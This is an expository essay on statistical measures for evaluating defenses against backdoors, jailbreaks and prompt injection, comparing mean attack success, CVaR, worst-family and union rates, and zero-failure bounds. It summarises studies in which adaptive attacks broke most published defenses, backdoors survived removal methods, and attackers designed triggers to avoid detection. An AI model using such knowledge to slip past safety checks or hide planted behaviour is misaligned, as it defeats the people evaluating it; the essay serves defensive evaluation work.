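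CVaR ignores losses below a threshold, which can also distort a system trained to minimize it. Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster facing two outcomes with true probabilities of 80% and 20%. Under the logarithmic loss, a standard penalty for forecasts, the best forecast is the true probabilities. If only losses above 0.5 count, the best forecast is about 61% and 39%. That forecast may be prudent for a decision, but it misstates the probabilities.

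### Why pooled attempts hide the difference

Suppose the evaluator skips the per-trigger rates and computes CVaR over the 2,000 single attempts. Each loss is now 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and under both defenses the share of successes, p, is 5%. The straight-line argument gives

CVaR_a = min(1, p/a).

*It begins with a boundary* (2023) derives this result from the minimum formula, and *Boosted CVaR Classification* (2021) derives it from the dual form by capping the weight of each of n cases at 1/(an). A and B now tie at every tail share because pooling removes the information about which trigger produced each success. For example, both score 0.50 at a = 10%.

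CVaR adds no information to the ASR in this setting, because it equals the ASR divided by a, capped at 1. *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) shows that with yes-or-no losses, minimizing CVaR selects the same models as minimizing the error rate, unless CVaR is 1 for every model, in which case they all tie. At a = 5%, a defense with an ASR of 6% and one with an ASR of 60% both have a CVaR of 1.

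A tail measure therefore needs losses that vary by degree. *Rethinking LLM Jailbreak Evaluation* (2026) argues that yes-or-no scoring is a habit carried over from image classification, where each input gets a single label. Sampling the same prompt many times gives it a success rate between 0 and 1, and grading each response gives a severity score. CVaR can use either one as the loss.

Even with graded losses, CVaR ranks models the same way as the mean when failures are rarer than the tail share. If the share of cases with any loss is at most a, the best threshold is t = 0 and CVaR is the mean divided by a. Consider a defense C that blocks eighteen triggers and leaves two at 50%. Its mean is 5%, like B's. At a = 10%, B and C both score 0.50, because the worst two triggers account for all the harm. CVaR separates them only when the tail is narrower. At a = 5%, B scores 1.00 and C scores 0.50.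 Similarly, if two models each misbehave on about one prompt in a thousand, a 95% CVaR over prompts ranks them exactly as the mean does.

### SHARP: a ranking of real models

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used 95% CVaR as their main score for eleven language models from 2024 and 2025. They gave every model the same 901 socially sensitive prompts and took one response to each. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, judged the responses for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable claims. (The first two were also among the models under test.) For each of the four kinds of harm, the researchers combined the judges' marks into a score h between 0 and 1, using a formula that lies between the average and the highest mark. The loss for a response was then

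L = −Σ log(1 − hᵢ),

apart from a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. Four scores of 0.3 give a loss of about 1.4, while four scores of 0.9 give 9.2.

The loss uses a logarithm so that scores don't bunch together near a maximum. Abhishek and colleagues also tried a loss that stays between 0 and 1, 1 − Π(1 − hᵢ), but its 95% CVaR was between 0.96 and 1.00 for ten of the eleven models. The logarithm spreads the scores out, but it also makes them depend heavily on whether the judges can tell a very bad response from an extremely bad one. Raising a single h from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3 to the loss.

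| Model | Mean loss | 95% CVaR | 95% interval for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.157 | 1.69 | 1.31 to 2.00 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.78 | 3.30 to 4.25 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.50 | 3.15 to 3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.560 | 3.87 | 3.48 to 4.27 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.589 | 3.90 | 3.34 to 4.67 |
| GPT-4o | 0.747 | 4.52 | 4.07 to 4.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1.209 | 5.29 | 4.95 to 5.61 |
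| DeepSeek Chat | 1.296 | 5.73 | 5.11 to 6.49 |
| Mistral Large | 1.322 | 5.99 | 5.28 to 6.88 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.968 | 7.93 | 6.65 to 9.33 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.40 | 6.89 to 10.17 |

The rows are in order of the mean, and the order by CVaR is almost the same. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro change places, and nothing else moves. Even that exchange is uncertain, since the intervals for the two models overlap widely on both scores. (Overlap alone doesn't settle the matter, because all the models answered the same prompts. In a proper paired comparison, Abhishek and colleagues could separate 44 of the 55 pairs of models by their CVaR.)

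Abhishek and colleagues overstate the difference between average and tail risk. They write that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but among models whose means are within 10% of each other, the largest gap in CVaR is about 13%. Their example of a "decision flip" is gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek Chat, which rank seventh and eighth on both scores and which the paired comparison could not separate. They also describe the mean's range as comparatively narrow. This is true in absolute terms, but in relative terms the mean varies more. The highest mean is almost fourteen times the lowest, while the highest CVaR is only five times the lowest.

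Replacing CVaR with the mean reversed the order of one pair in the ranking, and so did changing the tail share from 5% to 10% or to 2.5%. Dropping either Claude or Gemini from the panel of judges reversed three pairs, but dropping GPT-5.1 did not change the ranking.

The two columns are more informative together. The worst 5% of prompts account for over half of the total loss for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only about a fifth for Llama 3.1 405B. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the lowest average and the most concentrated harm, as one would expect if developers fix the common failures first. The tail loss can also be divided among the four kinds of harm. Bias contributes 44% of it for Llama 3.3 70B, while unreliable claims are the largest part for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 33%. A developer could use those figures to decide what to repair next, whatever the overall ranking.

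Abhishek and colleagues suggest setting a CVaR limit that a model must meet before anyone compares models on other grounds. A limit of 4.0 would admit the first five models in the table, and so would a limit of 0.6 on the mean.

SHARP's results don't show that the mean is safe for hidden behaviors, because its prompts included no planted triggers. Better models in SHARP tended to do better on both ordinary and difficult prompts, so the mean and CVaR moved together. A model with a planted backdoor is designed to break that pattern. The results do give reason to doubt that CVaR makes much difference in routine comparisons, where the cases are varied and nobody has set one up to trigger unusual behavior.

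### Choosing the tail and the unit

Rockafellar and Uryasev mention 90%, 95% and 99% as the usual levels, or tail shares of 10%, 5% and 1%. These are conventions from finance, and the choice of level can change which defense ranks higher. Suppose a defense D leaves every trigger with an 8% attack success rate. D has a higher mean than B, but B has a higher CVaR at any tail share below 62.5%. An evaluator who picks the tail share after seeing the results can therefore choose which defense ranks higher. It is safer to fix the tail share in advance, or to publish the score across the whole range, as in the table for A and B.

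The evaluator also chooses what counts as one trigger, since a trigger is often a set of similar inputs. If the evaluator lists five spellings of trigger 20 separately, and all five work, B faces twenty-four triggers and fails on five. Its CVaR at a = 10% rises from 0.50 to 1.00, and its mean rises from 5% to about 21%, though the defense is the same. Only the maximum is unaffected by this kind of relisting, which is one reason to report the worst attack family instead.

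### Few cases in the tail

The usual estimate of CVaR from N cases is the average of the largest a × N losses, where a is the tail share and a × N is rounded up. With a tail share of 5%, the estimate uses 46 of SHARP's 901 prompts, but only one trigger from a set of twenty.

This estimate is too high when the measured losses are noisy, because the largest ones are partly due to chance. A's true CVaR is 5%, but with a hundred attempts per trigger, the highest of the twenty measured rates will be about 9.4% on average, and the mean of the two highest, which is the estimate at a = 10%, will be about 8.8%. A still does far better than B, but a comparison between A and another defense with similarly even results would mostly reflect noise. The evaluator can correct for the bias by retesting the worst triggers with new attempts.

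Sampling error is also larger than for the mean. Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk*, show that with probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate from n cases exceeds the true CVaR by no more than

(2/a) × M^(1/(1+λ)) × (log(2/δ)/n)^(λ/(1+λ)).

M bounds the average of L^(1+λ), where λ, between 0 and 1, describes how extreme the losses can be. When λ = 1, the losses have a finite variance and the error shrinks with the square root of n. When λ = 0.5, it shrinks only with the cube root. Because of the factor 1/a, the bound is 20 times larger for a 5% tail than for the mean, and offsetting that at λ = 1 would take 400 times as many cases. For the related task of choosing the model with the lowest CVaR, Mulumudi and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this factor in the worst case.

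The problem is milder for success rates because they can't exceed 1. Their error typically grows more like 1/√a, as if only the cases in the tail counted, which is a factor of about 4.5 at a = 5%. The problem can be worse for SHARP's losses, which the logarithm stretches, and where the intervals for CVaR are between 3 and 13 times as wide as those for the mean.

Losses measured in money can be far more extreme, and then even the choice between two options may be fragile. Mulumudi and colleagues construct a case in which one option actually has the lower CVaR, but changing a single observation can reverse which option appears better in the data. The probability of drawing such a sample falls only slowly as the sample grows. They trace the problem to the threshold, which must be estimated from the same data and can jump when few losses lie near it.

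Judging errors also distort tail measures more than averages. Suppose a model never misbehaves, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. The measured ASR is 1%, while the 95% CVaR over single responses is 0.01/0.05, or 0.20. Mulumudi and colleagues propose an estimator that resists corrupted data by splitting the data into blocks, capping extreme losses within each block and taking the median across blocks. This is sensible when the extreme values are errors, but it can also erase a real surviving trigger. If the evaluator splits B's twenty triggers into five blocks of four, four blocks have an average loss of 0, so the median and B's estimated CVaR are also 0. (The estimator's guarantees require much larger samples, but with only one surviving trigger, more blocks would not change the median.) Statistical rules can't distinguish a false alarm from a backdoor by rarity alone, so someone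 has to look at the responses.

### Triggers missing from the test

The opponent in the dual form can multiply a case's weight by 20 or by 1,000, but a trigger that is not in the test has a weight of zero, which no multiplier can raise. If the evaluator did not know about trigger 20, B would have a CVaR of 0 at every tail share. A would still score 0.05, so B would now rank as safer by CVaR, as well as by the mean and the maximum.

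Löhr and colleagues point out that if the true distribution lies outside the set that the opponent can reach by reweighting the estimated one, the worst case over that set offers no protection. Instead of starting from one distribution, they collect all the distributions that are plausible given the data, called a *credal set*, and choose the prediction that does best against the worst of them. The set is wider where there are few similar examples. In their experiments, including some where the test data differed from the training data, this method reliably avoided catastrophic decisions with little loss in average performance.

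Their method assumes a known list of possible outcomes, such as a set of diagnoses, with only the probabilities uncertain. For hidden behaviors, the list is incomplete. An evaluator could add an entry for unknown triggers, give it a weight such as 2%, and assume that these triggers always succeed. At a = 5%, A would then score 0.43, and B, tested without trigger 20, would score 0.40. In both scores, 0.40 comes from the assumed 2%, which is not based on the test results.

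## The case for reporting the worst attack family

CVaR limits how far an imaginary opponent can shift weight toward the worst cases. Evaluators in computer security usually set no such limit. They assume that the attacker knows how the defense works and has plenty of resources, a convention that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 essay on military cryptography. Such an attacker studies the defense, then uses whichever attack works best against it, so the attacks that fail don't matter. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, therefore want evaluators to test defenses against the strongest attacker they can find.

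The argument fits jailbreaks better than planted backdoors. Someone writing a jailbreak can test it on the finished product, but someone planting a backdoor has to choose the trigger before or during training, perhaps before the defender has chosen a defense. That order helps the defender only partly, because attackers can read about published defenses and design a backdoor to avoid the signal that a defense detects, as in Fan and colleagues' stress test of TIARA. An attacker can also plant several kinds of backdoor and use whichever survives.

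### Worst-family rate and union rate

Suppose an evaluator tries several attack families on the same n test items, such as harmful requests. Let x(f, j) be 1 if family f succeeds on item j and 0 if it fails. There are two ways to take a worst case:

worst-family rate = max over f of (1/n) Σⱼ x(f, j)

union rate = (1/n) Σⱼ max over f of x(f, j)

The *worst-family rate* describes an attacker who uses one family on every request. The *union rate* is the share of requests that at least one family breaks, and it describes an attacker who tries every family on every request. If two families each break 30 of 100 requests, the worst-family rate is 30%. The union rate is 30% if they break the same requests and 60% if they have none in common. Papers call both an attack success rate. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the union its own symbol to distinguish it from the average over attempts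 and from the share of requests broken within N attempts.

If each of the twenty triggers in the running example counts as its own family, the worst-family rate is 5% for defense A and 100% for defense B. If an attacker tries every trigger once on each item and the attempts are independent, the union rate, the share of items on which at least one trigger succeeds, is 64% for A and 100% for B. A's low worst-family rate therefore doesn't protect against an attacker who tries every trigger.

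The worst-family rate also depends on how the triggers are grouped. If all twenty are fixed phrases, they belong to one family by the usual definition, and B's worst-family rate is 5%, the same as A's. If they are sorted into four families of five, B's rate is 20%. A family's rate is itself an average, so it can hide a surviving trigger just as the overall mean does. An evaluator who groups triggers by how they work still has to check each one individually.

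### From image classifiers to language models

Researchers who study image classifiers adopted worst-case scoring some years ago. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks in a package called AutoAttack. The attacks look for small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. An image counts as safe only if all four fail, so the result is a union rate. Croce and Hein gave two reasons for using several attacks. Some attacks failed badly on certain classifiers, though at least one of the four always did well, and attacks with similar success rates on a model may succeed on different images.

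*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack on 1,024 images per model and describes it as a response to a 2019 checklist for evaluators. The checklist called for using diverse attacks, confirming that each attack had run long enough, and adapting the attacks to the defense. AutoAttack helps with the first two. It runs with the same settings on every model, which makes models easier to compare, but those settings aren't tailored to any particular defense.

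Language models have no equivalent package. According to Nasr and colleagues, simple algorithms broke image defenses more reliably than people could, but automated attacks on text are slow, and skilled people routinely outdo them. One well-known automated attack tunes a string of twenty tokens over 500 steps, with 512 queries at each step. Many evaluators instead use fixed lists of prompts that worked against earlier models.

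Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using attacks adapted to each defense. In their original evaluations, most of the defenses had attack success rates near zero.

| Kind of defense | Defense | Success of the adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting | above 95% |
| | Prompt Sandwiching | above 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
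| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| | StruQ | every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI | above 90% |
| | PromptGuard | above 90% |
| | Model Armor | above 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Check that the attacker does not know about | Data Sentinel | above 80% |
| | MELON | 95% |

(The figure for Data Sentinel is the model's accuracy on the task that the attacker substituted, which was about as high as with no defense.)

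A benchmark's fixed attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and the reported rate against MetaSecAlign had been 2%. The MELON results separate the effect of searching from the effect of knowing the defense. An automated search with no information about MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and full information added 19 percentage points.

The researchers also ran a public competition with $20,000 in prizes. More than 500 people took part, and together they beat all forty challenges. On a subset of scenarios that both attempted, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the people 100%. The 100% counts a scenario as beaten if any of the hundreds of contestants beat it, so it doesn't measure what one person could do.

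The twelve defenses can't be ranked by these rates because the tests used different benchmarks, so PIGuard's 71% doesn't make it the safest. For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work, and another attack might have done better. They also set no tight limit on computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how much computing power that would take. Even so, the results are strong evidence against relying on a low average success rate across old attacks. At least for these defenses, that average was almost unrelated to what a determined attacker could do.

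### What the best single attack misses

A family usually has settings, such as the number of rounds of conversation, and the choice of settings can change both how often an attack works and on which requests. Maple and colleagues, whose finding about the average setting appeared earlier, propose two statistics to report alongside the best result. The *Variant Sensitivity Measure* (VSM) is

VSM = (best ASR − mean ASR) / best ASR.

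It is 0 when every setting works equally well and close to 1 when only one of many works. *Union Coverage* (UC) is the union rate over settings. Maple and colleagues measured both on 100 harmful requests, using one attack that repeatedly rewrites the request and another that puts it in a cipher.

| Attack | Model | Mean ASR | Best ASR | UC | VSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting, 9 settings | Mistral-7B | 39.7% | 69% | 88% | 0.43 |
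| Rewriting, 9 settings | Qwen3-0.6B | 51.6% | 75% | 93% | 0.31 |
| Cipher, 36 settings | Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Cipher, 36 settings | Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Cipher, 36 settings | Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

Out of 100 requests, the best single setting missed between 18 and 33 that some other setting broke. On Llama-3.1-8B, it broke 17 and missed 26. A developer who fixed only those 17 would leave the other 26 open to the same attack.

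A worst-family rate also needs a rule for scoring each family, because the table shows that the rule can change which family is worst. On Mistral-7B, rewriting is worse by the mean, at 39.7% against 15.9%, but the cipher is worse by the best setting, at 81% against 69%. Maple and colleagues anticipate the reply that the best result is what matters, because an attacker can achieve it. They agree that evaluators should report it, but an attacker who can switch settings from one request to the next can achieve more.

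VSM is easy to inflate by adding settings that don't work. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 cipher settings never worked. Without them, the mean would be 27.3% and the VSM would fall from 0.80 to 0.66, although the attack would be just as dangerous. Adding useless settings doesn't change UC, but some of the increase it shows comes from simply trying again.

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) ran the same attack repeatedly on Vicuna-7B, an older model, with no defense in place. Each run succeeded on about 74 of 100 harmful requests, but not always the same ones, and the correlation between two runs was 0.62. These figures imply that at least one of two runs would succeed on about 81 requests. Because repetition alone raises the success rate, a fair control for a union over 36 settings would be 36 runs of the best setting. Chouldechova and colleagues similarly ask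 that an attack credited with its best result in many tries beat the same number of plain repetitions of the harmful request.

Alotaibi and Ahmed also found a case where testing a second attack family changed the assessment of a defense. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, one at a time, and attacked each with two kinds of automated search. One search tried a median of 720 candidate prompts per request and the other only 24. The smaller search's success rate was 46 to 68 points lower against six of the safeguards. But it did better against the seventh, a separate "guard" model that classifies prompts and responses, succeeding on 19.3% of attempts compared with 3.0% for the larger search. The confidence intervals for those two rates did not overlap.

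According to the published counts, the larger search got past the guard on 9 of 300 attempts and the other search on 58, with 3 in common. The mean ASR is 11.2%, the worst-family rate 19.3% and the union rate 21.3%. The guard was the best of the seven safeguards against the larger search, but anyone who had tested it with only that search would have expected it to let through 3% of attacks.

### Backdoor defenses, family by family

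The largest comparison of backdoor defenses by attack comes from image research. *The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček et al., 2025) tested 15 defenses against five attacks in about 2,800 experiments. The kind of trigger made little difference on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but a large difference on CIFAR-100, which has photographs in 100 classes. There, two defenses, PDB and NAD, cut the ASR of simple triggers to 1% or less while the model kept an accuracy of 60% to 70%. Narcissus, an attack that leaves the labels of its poisoned images correct, was much harder to remove. Some defenses stopped it only by reducing the model's accuracy to single digits. The most usable compromise left an ASR of about 22% and an accuracy of about 53%.

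A simple attack can be the worst one for a given defense. Compatibility clustering, a method that filters the training data, left BadNets, one of the oldest and simplest backdoor attacks, with an ASR of 93.8%. An evaluator therefore can't test only sophisticated triggers and assume that the simple ones will fail. A low worst-family rate also isn't enough without the model's accuracy, because a model that has stopped working also stops responding to triggers.

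Abad and colleagues used each defense's default settings, and they think this probably made several look worse than they are. When they repeated one setup ten times, the ASR varied widely for more than half the defenses. The maximum ASR over single runs therefore reflects unlucky runs as well as difficult attacks.

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) give figures in *TARE* that show how large this luck can be. They mainly study how much a defense reduces accuracy, but they also report how much of the backdoor remains. They separately trained fourteen image classifiers with the same BadNets trigger, which worked about 96% of the time before any defense, and applied nine defense settings to each.

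| Defense setting | Mean ASR left | Highest ASR left | Models at 5% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.8% | 1.2% | 14 of 14 |
| Fine-pruning, 40% | 1.4% | 1.9% | 14 of 14 |
| Fine-pruning, 30% | 1.6% | 4.5% | 14 of 14 |
| Fine-tuning, fast | 1.8% | 2.1% | 14 of 14 |
| NAD | 2.2% | 13.8% | 13 of 14 |
| Fine-pruning, 20% | 6.2% | 31.8% | 10 of 14 |
| ANP | 50.9% | 96.5% | 3 of 14 |
| Fine-tuning, medium | 61.3% | 91.4% | 1 of 14 |
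| Fine-tuning, slow | 85.6% | 94.0% | 0 of 14 |

With a limit of 5%, the mean and the maximum lead to the same decision for eight of the nine settings. The first four pass on both scores and the last four fail on both, although the mean for fine-pruning at 20% is only just over the limit. NAD would pass on its mean of 2.2% but fail on its maximum, because one of its fourteen models kept a backdoor that worked 13.8% of the time.

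These fourteen models are repeats of one attack, though, so the highest value measures consistency, not the success rate of the worst attack family. In a different setup in the same paper, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD brought the BadNets ASR to 5% or less in all 33 trials. Against four other attacks, the same three defenses did so in 1 of 69 trials. More BadNets trials would only have made an evaluator more confident in the wrong conclusion that these defenses work against backdoors in general. The attacker's training routine can also matter. When Xu, Xu and Zhu changed how the learning rate fell while the backdoored model was training, the same defenses removed BadNets in only 15 of 33 trials.

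The kind of trigger also matters for text. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) describes a defense that uses a language model to generate likely triggers, and leads with its average ASR. In one set of results, the ASR after the defense was 7.8% for inserted sentences, 11.3% for a writing style, 18.5% for inserted words and 29.1% for a particular sentence structure. The mean of the four is 16.7%, a little more than half the rate for sentence structure.

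### More families, higher scores

The measured maximum, like the estimate of CVaR, tends to be too high when the measurements are noisy. Suppose an evaluator divides 2,000 attempts among attack families that each have a true ASR of 5%. The true worst-family rate is 5% for any number of families, but the measured rate rises as more families are tested.

| Families tested | Attempts on each | Highest measured ASR, on average |
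|---|---|---|
| 5 | 400 | 6.3% |
| 20 | 100 | 9.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 20.3% |

*De-biasing "bias" measurement* (2022) describes the same effect in measures of how far a model's performance differs between groups of people, again with the total sample held constant. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) gives an upper limit for it. With M independent estimates,

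bias ≤ √( ((M − 1)/M) × sum of the variances ).

For twenty families with 100 attempts each, the actual bias is 4.4 points, below the limit of 9.5. The bias is largest when the true rates are nearly equal, so it makes an even defense like A look worse. B's measured maximum has no bias because its triggers either always work or never do. A developer who tests more families will also tend to publish a worse score, which discourages broader testing.

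Reporting a confidence interval for each family reduces the problem. To be 95% confident in all twenty intervals at once, an evaluator can set each at 99.75%, which divides the 5% chance of error by twenty. A family with 9 successes in 100 attempts then has an interval from roughly 3% to 21%. This includes 5%, so the result isn't evidence that the family is worse than the others. Trigger 20 under B, with 100 successes in 100 attempts, has an interval from about 93% to 100%, which is too high to be a product of testing many families. The evaluator can also retest the worst family with new attempts, as with CVaR.

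Neither remedy corrects a judge that makes more mistakes on some attacks than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a judge that marked responses containing only placeholder tokens as harmful. They suspect that attacks using nonsense strings produce more of these errors, because the strings can confuse the model into rambling. The maximum over families may then come from the family with the most false alarms. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand for this reason, and checking a maximum this way requires reading only one family's responses.

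### When every defense fails

A score that puts almost every defense above 90% does little to help someone choose between them. Blocking nineteen triggers also doesn't improve B's score, as with CVaR when the tail is narrow. Nasr and colleagues themselves consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers, and an unlimited worst case does not measure that benefit.

The usual reply is to fix the attacker's budget, for example at 100 queries per request, and report the worst family within it. Under Chouldechova and colleagues' scheme, a test should state the attacker's resources and constraints, the goals, and the definition of success. The budget needs a unit that means the same thing for every family. Alotaibi and Ahmed count candidate prompts. Without that count, the guard's 19.3% would seem to come from a stronger search, although the search was thirty times smaller.

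Nasr and colleagues would object to a low budget. They consider a defense insecure if a cluster of ordinary hardware can break it in 24 hours, however many attacks using less compute it stops. That is the right standard for claiming that a defense is secure. But a budget that real attackers could afford is more informative for choosing between two imperfect defenses, provided that the evaluator sets it before seeing the results and raises it as attacks get cheaper.

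A more basic limitation is that the maximum, like CVaR, covers only the attack families that someone tried. Apart from noise and judging errors, it is a lower bound on the true worst case.

One partial answer is for the developer to build the defense without any examples of one family, test it on that family, and repeat the process for each of the others. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) did this with network intrusion detectors. One detector still caught 94.6% of known attacks after the researchers altered them to avoid detection, but only 22.8% of attacks from families missing from its training. Detection of unseen families could also vary a lot between training runs, so the paper recommends publishing each run's results separately.

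The gap doesn't always appear. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports the same kind of test on a detector of attempts to extract a model's confidential instructions. The detector caught between 99.9% and 100% of attacks from each of four hidden families, with no false alarms. But all four families had the same goal, so they may have had more in common than four unrelated backdoors would. A hidden family can stand in for an unknown one only to the extent that the unknown one resembles families researchers have already found.

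## The case that clean test results cannot rule out a rare failure

Suppose a new defense, E, blocks all twenty triggers in all 2,000 attempts. Its mean ASR, worst-family rate, and CVaR at every tail share are all 0%, but these figures don't measure the probability that the model will misbehave in use. A clean test puts only a loose upper limit on the rate of rare failures, and no limit on the rate of failures that depend on inputs the evaluator never samples.

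### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a model fails on one test prompt, and assume that the n prompts are independent draws from the same source. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The *zero-failure bound* at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

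p ≈ 3/n.

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand published this rule for medical readers in 1983. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has performed 30 operations without a death can't rule out a death rate of nearly 10%.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests. Zero failures in 520 prompts still allows a failure rate of 0.57%, or one in 174. At that rate, a million similar prompts would produce about 5,700 failures.

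The bound is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate may well be zero. The bound also depends on how many real failures the judge recognizes. If the judge recognizes only half of them, 520 clean verdicts are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.15%.

### Lessons from aircraft software

Engineers faced this problem long before language models. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a requirement that civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure.

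They asked what an observer with no prior opinion about a program should expect after it has run for t₀ hours without failing. If failures arrive at a constant average rate, the probability of another t clean hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so after 1,000 clean hours there is an even chance that the next 1,000 will be clean too. For an even chance of another billion clean hours, the observer must already have seen a billion, which would take about 114,000 years on one machine.

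A stronger prior belief in a system's reliability shortens the test, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In one example, an observer wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only a thousand. To reach that conclusion after a clean test, the observer must have more or less believed the million-hour figure from the start.

Finding and fixing failures also has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give data from testing a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so the ones that remain are rare. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.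 A developer who removes hidden behaviors as testers find them should likewise expect the surviving triggers to be the ones that testers seldom hit.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that their 1993 paper set no fixed limit on what testing can establish, though people often cite it for one, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on how much testing someone can afford, and cheaper computers have moved it. As the number of tests grows, other doubts matter more, such as whether the program that checks the results is correct. Tests of language models often use another language model to check the results.

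### How far a clean result should shift a belief

Kaur asks how much a clean test should raise confidence in a developer's claim that a new model fails half as often as an old one. The old model's failure rate was p, and the evaluator runs n prompts on the new model and sees no failures.

If the rate is still p, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the developer is right, it is (1 − p/2)ⁿ. The ratio of the two is the *likelihood ratio*:

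Λ = [(1 − p) / (1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

By Bayes' rule, the evaluator multiplies the old odds that the rate is still p by Λ to get the new odds. A value of Λ near 0 is strong evidence for the lower rate, and a value of 1 is no evidence. For small p, Λ is close to exp(−np/2), so shifting the odds tenfold takes about 4.6/p prompts.

| Rate p | Chance of 520 clean prompts at rate p | The same at rate p/2 | Λ | Prompts for a tenfold shift |
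|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 77.1% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 99.7% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

A clean test result is weaker evidence of improvement when the failure rate p is lower, because both versions of the model pass nearly every time. If the old model fails on 0.01% of prompts, it passes all 520 prompts in 95% of tests, and the improved model does so in 97%. After a clean test, an evaluator who started with even odds would still put the chance that the model has the higher failure rate at just over 49%.

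Kaur derives the size of the shift needed from the prior odds and how much worse an unsafe release would be than an unnecessary delay. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad needs a hundredfold shift. That takes 915 clean prompts when p is 1% and 92,097 when p is 0.01%.

For a backdoor, the usual comparison is between a failure rate of p and a rate of zero, rather than between p and half of p. The likelihood ratio after n clean results is then (1 − p)ⁿ, and shifting the odds tenfold takes about half as many prompts as in the halving case, or roughly 23,000 when p is 0.01%. The number of prompts needed still grows in proportion to 1/p, so for a test of any size, some failure rates are low enough that a clean result provides almost no evidence against them.

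### When a clean benchmark is strong evidence

The same formula also supports ordinary benchmarks. Suppose the evaluator can run at most N independent prompts. Kaur's first theorem is that a clean result can shift the odds tenfold whenever p is above roughly 4.6/N, and the second is that no clean result can when p is below that. The boundary is about 0.9% with 520 prompts and about 0.005% with 100,000.

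Clean results are therefore good evidence about common failures. For example, 520 clean prompts cut the odds that a model complies with 1% of plainly harmful requests by a factor of almost 14. Criticism of benchmarks sometimes leads people to conclude that clean results are close to worthless, and Kaur objects to that conclusion. Medicine had a similar problem with small drug trials that found no side effects, and researchers responded by working out how large a trial has to be to support a given claim.

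Kaur also claims that a clean result can be stronger evidence than one observed failure. With 520 prompts, this is true at rates above 0.133%, and at 1% the clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence. The claim is correct but easy to misread. At a rate of 1%, 520 prompts would produce about five failures on average, so seeing only one is also evidence for the lower rate, and seeing none is stronger evidence for it. A clean result outweighs a failure that counts against the model only when p is between about 0.133% and 0.267%.

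A single reproducible failure also shows that the model is capable of the behavior, which no clean result can rule out. For a backdoor, that capability may matter more than the attack success rate.

Evaluators can cross the boundary without more prompts if they have a better way to provoke the behavior. If a team of attackers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed campaign shifts the odds ninefold toward the model being acceptable. About 4,400 clean prompts would produce the same shift when p is 0.1%. If the team would instead succeed against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would shift the odds less than that one did. The attack has to work much better on unsafe models than on acceptable ones, so a high success rate alone is not enough.

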